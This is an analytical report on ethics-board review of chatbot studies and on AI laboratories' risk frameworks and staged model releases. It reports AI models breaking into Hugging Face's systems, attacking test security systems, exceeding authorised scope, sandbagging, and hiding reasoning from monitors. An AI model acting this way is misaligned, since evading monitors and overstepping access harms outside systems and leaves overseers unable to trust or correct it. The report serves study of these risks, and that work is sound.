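In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and collected more than 300,000 messages. Participants received $100 for finishing.

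The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine groups, combining three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. Some participants could talk about anything. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped technology. Each week, participants answered questions about their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

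MIT and OpenAI jointly obtained approval from WCG IRB, a board outside both organisations. Participants explicitly consented to the use of their conversations. Before passing the data to MIT, OpenAI removed any identifying details that participants had accidentally included. The consent form and every survey listed places to get mental health support. The researchers monitored daily use for extreme cases and found none.

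On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also spent less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season or a holiday, caused these changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, but the differences were small. An extra standard deviation of daily use was associated with about 0.1 points more emotional dependence on a five-point scale. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations.

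The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence. At typical levels of use, both voice groups reported less loneliness and less dependence than the text group. This advantage faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

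Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for how long people talked, but the version of the chatbot affected that time. The engaging-voice group averaged 6.2 minutes a day and the text group 4.4. If an engaging voice harms people partly by keeping them talking, this adjustment could hide some of the harm. The results also cover only the 39% of participants who completed the study. The final scores would not include someone who became distressed and quit in the second week, the person an ethics board would most want to know about.

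The transcripts show why a board can't rely on a chatbot's instructions alone. Automated classifiers flagged about 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% in the text version. They also flagged about 4% of the neutral voice's messages for overlooking a user's distress without suggesting another person to contact. Classifiers make mistakes, and Fang and colleagues suggest that voice chats may score badly because the chatbot cuts people off. Still, a board couldn't have learned these rates from the prompts, which told one voice to be professional and the other to be warm.

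### Which tier the trial belongs in

The trial could not qualify for the behavioural exemption because it ran for four weeks. The average participant talked for about five minutes a day, or roughly two and a half hours in total, which would have been short enough in a single day. The HHS committee rejected a similar design in which nursing home residents listened to music every night for two weeks. It considered the music harmless but did not consider two weeks brief.

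That leaves expedited or full review, and the choice depends on whether the trial posed more than minimal risk. Expedited review seems defensible because the participants were consenting adults, the daily task was short, and nearly half of them already used ChatGPT's text version at least a few times a week. But about 70% had never used the voice version, and the researchers were studying loneliness and dependence because they thought chatbots might affect both, so a cautious reviewer could reasonably have sent the trial to a full meeting.

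If the researchers shortened the trial to one two-hour session on harmless topics, it would probably be exempt, provided they protected people's privacy. But they could no longer see dependence develop, which was the point of the study. The rules encourage short experiments by making them quicker to approve, though the chatbot harms people worry about most may take months to appear.

If the participants were 15-year-olds instead of adults, even the two-hour version would lose this exemption. The four-week version could still get expedited review if its risk was minimal, because including children doesn't automatically raise the review tier. The researchers would normally need permission from a parent and agreement from the teenager. They would also have to decide what to tell parents if a teenager confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. Talking to chatbots every day is already ordinary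 for many teenagers, but that doesn't make it safe. Review at a full meeting would be better, at least until the board had seen results from similar studies.

Now suppose the participants are adults but the researchers tell them that the chatbot is a human volunteer. A single harmless session could still be exempt if people had agreed in advance to be misled. For a four-week study, the board would have to approve an incomplete consent process, and the condition about rights and welfare would be hard to meet because people might spend a month confiding in someone they believed was real, then learn it was software. That resembles the humiliation in the dating-app example, so the study should go to the full board, which might well refuse it. If people didn't know they were in a study, as in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, the exemption would be unavailable and the researchers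 would need a complete waiver of consent.

Users know that a companion persona is an AI, but it acts like a close friend, remembers personal details and says it has missed them, which raises a concern about dependence. In the MIT trial, the engaging voice was associated with less dependence than text at typical use, which suggests that more warmth does not always mean more risk. However, an expressive voice is much milder than a character that asks the user not to leave. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial did become more dependent, though people prone to dependence may be more likely to choose companions in the first place.

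A study of a companion persona is hard to call minimal risk because the persona is meant to create attachment, so the study should normally go to a full board. The board could require the researchers to cap daily use, stop the study for anyone whose weekly dependence score rises sharply, and withdraw the companion gradually at the end.

### Whether boards are equipped to judge AI studies

Eto and colleagues write that traditional boards "struggle to keep pace" with AI, and that this leads to delays and gaps in risk assessment. They know the system well, since one works at a review board and two at the Mayo Clinic. But they make this claim to support their own alternative, so it shouldn't count as a measurement of how boards perform.

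The universities' own documents suggest that expertise in AI is unevenly spread. Washington generally consults AI specialists when it reviews studies in the second and third stages. This is good practice, but it is also an admission that ordinary members can't always assess the technology. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026), a presentation by a radiology researcher who has reviewed studies at Emory University since 2016, notes that institutional approaches to AI studies are still evolving.

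Policies also differ enough that similar studies could get different treatment. Washington has changed how it interprets the definition of a human subject, because AI can sometimes re-identify people in data without names. Some studies of such data now need board review there that didn't before and might not elsewhere. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* lets the university adapt the federal approval criteria for minimal-risk research that no federal agency funds or regulates. The AI guidance wouldn't cover a Washington psychologist's study of a chatbot if the study didn't use the medical school's patients or data.

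These differences show that boards work from different rules, but not that they reach different decisions. A better test would be to send the same chatbot study to fifty boards and compare the tiers they chose and the changes they required. If only half of them called the MIT trial minimal risk, researchers would have good reason to doubt the standard. Even if nearly all the boards agreed, they could still have missed the same danger.

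The most plausible defence of the present system is that boards can apply their existing principles if they have better information. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) takes this approach. Researchers who use AI must fill in an extra form covering matters such as false outputs, bias and how participants will learn about the AI, but the university says the form does not change its expectations for review. Eto takes a similar position in *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool*, a guide to AI-specific risks that she says should complement rather than replace standard review.

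This defence is mostly right. A board needs to be told that participants will have a month of emotional conversations with a chatbot and that a company will store them. It can then see, without a special theory of chatbots, that the study needs a crisis plan and that participants should know who will read their messages. For a study like the MIT trial, with willing adults and a known product, a good application would give an ordinary board most of what it needs.

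But some important facts don't exist when the researchers apply, such as the details of an update that the vendor hasn't built yet. After an update, the board may need to review the study again. Such reviews can be fast. Indiana's median for changes to approved studies was between two and five days, and Mount Sinai's was seven days for expedited changes. But when a change went to Mount Sinai's full board, the median was 36 days, longer than the whole MIT trial.

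## Risk levels that laboratories use for releases

AI laboratories sort models into risk levels by what someone could do with them or what the models could do by themselves, whereas ethics boards sort studies by what might happen to the participants. A model's level determines which safeguards the company needs before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful main example because it covers every step from the first test to the final recommendation.

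### Which version is in force

Version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, still appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published, but the company's practices have since changed. Much of the document that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal. On September 28, the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. One of those practices requires structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) can continue. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before each new stage of a model's development or release.

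OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document from May 2026, did not replace version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said at the time "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The May document also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But its top two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons match version 2's High and Critical levels almost word for word, so OpenAI now uses those definitions for legal compliance too.

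### Which risks get a level

OpenAI assigns levels only to risks that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe in the sense above. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also either happen at once or be impossible to remedy.

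Three areas pass all five tests, and each has two levels. High means a model makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and Critical means it opens a route with no precedent. The table paraphrases the thresholds in version 2.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human help |
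| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically finds and exploits flaws that attackers could use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

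At the High level, OpenAI requires strong security around the model in all three areas. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. At the Critical level, OpenAI's rules require it to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

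Nuclear weapons don't meet the measurability criterion, because OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. They therefore have no risk level, although they are plainly severe. OpenAI lists them as a research category, for which it is still developing tests. Its reasons are fair, since a chatbot can't supply fissile material, but a risk that nobody can measure may still be large, and a release can go ahead without a score for it.

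Another research category is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could undermine every other measurement. OpenAI plans to respond by either finding a test method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

### From the first test to the recommendation

A hypothetical coding model is unusually good at finding security flaws. The framework applies to it because OpenAI plans to sell access. The company first runs scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that it can repeat for every new model. It tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals, and it gives that version the best available tools and settings. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways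 to make it do dangerous work.

For each automated test, OpenAI chooses an indicative threshold in advance, a score that signals the model may have reached High or Critical. Judgment matters most when a model narrowly misses the threshold, as in a hypothetical case where it scores 57% on a set of hacking tasks with a threshold of 60%. Staff put the results, and anything that might affect how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

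The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as attacks by human experts, outside evaluations or, for biological risks, laboratory studies. OpenAI relies on automated tests for the routine work because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major training run. When reports in 2025 said that OpenAI's reviews had become much shorter, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. That is plausible for tests a computer can mark, but people still need time to think about surprising scores.

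If the group decides that the coding model is High, the model needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. To address the risk from malicious users, OpenAI could argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch these users in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. Each argument needs its own evidence. To test monitoring, for instance, OpenAI might measure how often hired attackers can open new accounts without detection, or how long staff take to fix a known way around the refusals.

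The report also has to cover the risk that a model causes harm without anyone asking it to. For this risk, OpenAI could argue that the model can't carry out a long attack alone, that it follows instructions reliably, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. These arguments are harder to test because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It now rightly calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question on a hacking test will score close to zero, but the score shows only that the model refuses those questions when someone asks them plainly.

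The Safety Advisory Group then compares the two reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework sets no numerical threshold. The "minimal risk" standard that ethics boards use is also vague, but boards can compare a study's risks with those of daily life, whereas there is no familiar benchmark for an acceptable chance of helping a terrorist.

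### When tests can't rule out a threshold

The evidence often doesn't show clearly whether a model has reached a risk threshold. According to OpenAI's May document, this is partly because some tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't prove that it has. For example, a model that fails an easy biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but it could know enough facts to pass and still be useless in a laboratory.

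OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a risk threshold when it can't rule that out. It did this for biology in 2025 and for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. This is sensible at the High level, where wrongly applying the label mainly leads to extra security and some refusals that annoy honest users. Wrongly assuming that the model was harmless could lead to a wave of automated attacks.

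Precaution is far more disruptive at Critical, because the written response is to halt all development. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra, but did not classify it at that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. That was a serious step, but milder than a halt to all development. In Version 2, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the update was still under way when Astra came close.

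The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, found that the model had reached one of the company's chemical and biological thresholds but not the next. This is more informative than a single label because it shows which protections the company must have in place now and what it should test for next. But where the company sets a threshold matters as much as the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research, so a finding of "not reached" under the new definitions can't be compared directly with one made under the old.

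### How the three frameworks compare

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that grew stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3, for example, includes classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers about biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0, announced on February 24, 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections but depends more on written argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version's main parts as a Risk Report every three to six months, a roadmap of safety goals, and points at which senior leaders or the board can veto a large advance in capability.

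Google DeepMind (2025) bases its Frontier Safety Framework on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. The table uses the framework's September 2025 update.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3 with later changes | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
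| Levels | High and Critical in each area | Separate thresholds for each risk | Critical Capability Levels for each risk |
| What a level requires | High: strong security, plus safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | ASL-3 protections, a Risk Report that argues the case, and possible vetoes for large advances | Measures to reduce the risk, and a written safety case before outside release |
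| Before internal use? | High: security in every area, and safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale use in cybersecurity. Critical: yes | Yes, a review before internal deployment | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research levels |

Different laboratories' risk levels don't correspond to one another. OpenAI uses "critical" for the higher of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses the word in the name of every level. A customer therefore learns very little about which of two companies' models is safer from reading that both are below "critical".

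Internal use deserves more attention than it used to get, because a model that only employees can use may still have access to the company's code and computers and may help train its successor. Under version 2, OpenAI can release a model that is High in self-improvement without extra safeguards against misuse if its security is good enough. This makes some sense, because the danger from self-improvement comes mostly from what the model does inside the laboratory.

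### Harms that the levels leave out

A chatbot that persuades voters, makes lonely people dependent or reveals private conversations could stay below OpenAI's High level. The five criteria explain most of this. Emotional dependence is not immediate, since it usually grows over months, and friends or a doctor can often help. A leak of one person's messages can ruin that person's life, but it is far less severe than thousands of deaths. It also wouldn't be net new, because people could already leak messages in 2021.

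Persuasion is the most disputed omission. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for models that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed a response from society as a whole. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society must respond to many kinds of persuasion, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from watching for the extreme kind. He is right about that, because a model that persuasive could talk a bank employee into a transfer or a laboratory worker into handing over a sample, and so could cause harms that OpenAI still tracks.

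Other processes cover part of the gap. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to three of them: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; limits on the use of its products for political campaigns and lobbying; and investigations of influence operations. The May 2026 document brings harmful manipulation back as a risk category, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. This expectation has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and a real audience, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but monitoring starts only when people are already exposed.

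OpenAI handles emotional reliance through research on how people relate to its models, such as the trial with MIT. It handles privacy through a security and privacy programme that follows international standards and protects customers' data from theft and improper access. Neither process has a published level at which a release must wait. A product manager knows that a launch depends on safeguards if the model is High in biology, but has no comparable rule to follow if heavy users have become more dependent on a new voice.

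### Companies that write their own thresholds

The companies that want to release the models also write the thresholds, and much of the wording is loose enough to interpret in their favor. Reasonable people could disagree about whether help is "meaningful" or a target "reasonably hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that the framework does not describe OpenAI's capability tests in detail, so an outsider can't tell in advance which score would place a model at the High level. Version 2 also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends those levels as a scale that helped people think about how models differed. With only two levels left, a model just below High and one far below it can get the same label.

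The second test for Critical self-improvement has a different weakness. It comes late, because it requires a fivefold speed-up for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure, it would by then have made about fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a research agent better than any human. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was already developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI.

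The companies' best reply is that few outsiders know the models well enough to write better thresholds, and that a published threshold is easier to criticise than an unpublished judgement. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major releases, and can bring in outside testers. In November 2026, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that they would see training data, unreleased models and technical documentation. This is an improvement on self-assessment, but Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They may find that a monitor misses bad behaviour, but they will have no say over whether a model that narrowly fails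 a hacking test should be rated High.

### The clause on competitors

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a tracked area if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

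The argument for the clause is that safeguards do little good if a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, and that in that case OpenAI's refusals mostly inconvenience honest biologists. The argument holds only if the two models are interchangeable. OpenAI's model may be more capable, easier to use or available to far more people, in which case removing its safeguards would add to the danger.

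The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also a weak limit. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still meet the requirement. If other companies had the same clause, they could all end up only slightly more protective than the least careful firm in the industry. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, when a competitor has just released a product with fewer restrictions.

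### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised not to train models beyond a certain level of danger unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise includes being ready to pause development or deployment when the promised protections are missing. Anthropic dropped the automatic pause in version 3.0 of the policy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

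Anthropic gave two main reasons for scaling back its safety policy. The first was that its thresholds had proved too blurred to work as clear triggers for action. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) explains that the company's biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. The second was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if one company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

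The first reason is weaker than it looks. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty and assumed the worse answer, at least at its High level. Anthropic could have done the same with its pause, though it would then have risked stopping work for months over a danger that didn't exist. Kaplan's argument is better, but it applies to almost any burdensome promise a leading laboratory could make, and Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made this one.

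Zvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, before it broke the promise in practice. But he thinks people relied on the promise in making important decisions, and that the reversal makes future agreements between laboratories and governments harder. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy and joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, thinks the specific commitments were themselves the mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

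In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined, by January 2027. It completed the goal on October 6, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was concrete and useful, but it did not require the company to delay a model if it missed the goal.

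Companies still stop work when no automatic rule requires it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the incident was not the only reason for its stricter rules, but a real attack seems to have had more effect than a test score.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is much harder to meet than the old policy's, since a company can believe that safe AI is possible while lacking adequate safeguards for the model it is training. He also proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development.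 If such a law covered every serious competitor, Kaplan's main argument against stopping would no longer apply.

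## Stages of release and the conditions for moving between them

A model's risk level determines which safeguards it needs, but the company still has to decide who will use the model first. Releasing the model to each wider group gives the company evidence it couldn't get from the previous one, but also exposes more people to the model's mistakes.

### Six stages of access

The stages below form a simplified sequence. Companies often skip or combine some of them, and many models never reach the last.

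| Stage | People at risk | What the company can learn | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research use | Researchers, and outsiders if the model escapes its test environment | What the model can do, and how it behaves in tests | Yes, by stopping the work |
| Internal use by staff | Employees, and anyone whose data or systems the model can reach | How it behaves in real jobs | Yes |
| Selected outside testers | Testers, and the owners of any system it attacks by mistake | Failures that staff overlooked | Yes, but testers keep what they have learned |
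| Vetted customers | Customers' employees and clients | Whether it is useful, and which safeguards block honest work | Yes, but customers may already rely on it |
| General access | All users, and anyone they use it against | Rare failures, and misuse by strangers | Yes, but this doesn't undo earlier harm |
| Published weights | Anyone affected by any copy | What independent researchers find | No |

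Internal research use can put outsiders at risk even though nobody outside the company has the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. California later sued OpenAI, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general counted the break-in among 80 alleged incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Access limits what outside testers can learn. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers' intentions, will examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

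Publishing a model's weights differs from every earlier stage because the company no longer controls who runs the model. It can shut down a hosted chatbot within minutes, but it can't delete copies from thousands of other people's computers, and those people can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Publication also lets researchers study the model without asking permission and lets users keep it if the company stops offering it.

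### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In its best-known early staged release, OpenAI made four increasingly large versions of GPT-2 public during 2019, instead of admitting more people to the same version. GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting what came next. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

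OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It hoped to watch how people used each version before publishing the next, and to give researchers time to study misuse and build tools to detect machine-written text. It also gave research partners early access to the full model, including groups at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

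*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse. People surveyed by the Cornell partners rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, so it would miss about 50 in every thousand fake articles. The Middlebury group found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies.

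It's hard to say whether the delay helped. Nine months without obvious misuse could mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, that its caution worked, or that people misused the model without getting caught. OpenAI also lost control of the schedule in August, when two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

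Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, later proposed a scale of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels are fully closed, gradual release, hosted access through a website, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More openness lets more people inspect and improve a system but leaves the developer less able to prevent misuse.

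The scale measures how much control users get, not how many users there are. A chatbot with 100 million users is less open than a model that only fifty people have downloaded. A company can therefore stage a release by admitting more people, giving them more control, or enabling features one at a time, and each approach needs different evidence.

### What OpenAI asks for before each move

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described three stages for its models: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage.

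Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment) and whether monitors can spot bad behaviour in its reasoning and actions. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account of these tests. Some check for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave on realistic tasks. OpenAI also installs the classifiers that public users will get, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

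OpenAI treats this first move as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

Before releasing a model externally, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety evaluations and tests the model's safeguards with automated attacks. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. Staff re-examine the alerts that monitors raised during internal use, in case the model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI publishes the main results in a system card.

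This order makes sense because a few weeks of real work inside the company can expose problems that no artificial test would. But OpenAI's account doesn't include pass marks or a minimum time for each stage. If the monitors raised 40 serious alerts in a month of staff use, an outsider couldn't tell whether that would stop the release, delay it by a week or add a sentence to the system card. Infobae reports that Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, plans to study in 2027 how the company uses test results to decide whether a model is ready.

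The quality of the written argument is also uncertain. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. But in September it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

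The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company moves a model through these stages when the evidence changes quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

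OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Later that month, many Astra and cybersecurity research projects were still on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements.

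In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Experts had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, because Astra might have seen the answers to an older test in training. During the newer test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

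That is strong evidence of ability. The evidence for the safeguards is more mixed, though it improved a lot. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so other safeguards would have to catch those requests.

OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

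However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reported that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI found this mostly when it asked for evasion, and has no evidence that Astra cheated on the trap. Still, a perfect score is less reassuring when the model can hide what it is doing.

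OpenAI released Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days".

OpenAI planned to release Astra's dangerous features later than the model itself. At launch, Astra could do defensive jobs such as reviewing code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers would get the advanced features first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders. OpenAI had added Blue and a second tier, Red, in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends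 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

The whole process, from "cannot rule out" to release, took 27 days. The review clearly had some effect, since OpenAI stopped work, delayed parts of the release and restricted what most people could do with the model. But the general public got access too soon after the first customers for the gap to reveal much. Security professionals also behave differently from ordinary users, so a few days without incidents among them would be weak evidence about everyone else. For the model as a whole, the first stage mostly determined who got access first and did little to test whether wider release was safe, and the limits on hacking features probably did far more for safety.

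Even a short wait for access puts commercial pressure on a company. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the staggered launch frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon. Ethics boards don't usually face such pressure from thousands of people waiting for a study to start.

### The release that OpenAI held back

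OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a model might, for example, open files or change systems that its user never asked it to touch.

Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for doing well on this. A new version of a model can evidently lose a property that the previous version had, so a company can't apply the old safety result to the new version just because it has the same name.

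On November 18, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back, though it had gone ahead with others. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated October 26, and links to an announcement of GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model on November 5 and says it was trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for people who attack systems to test them.

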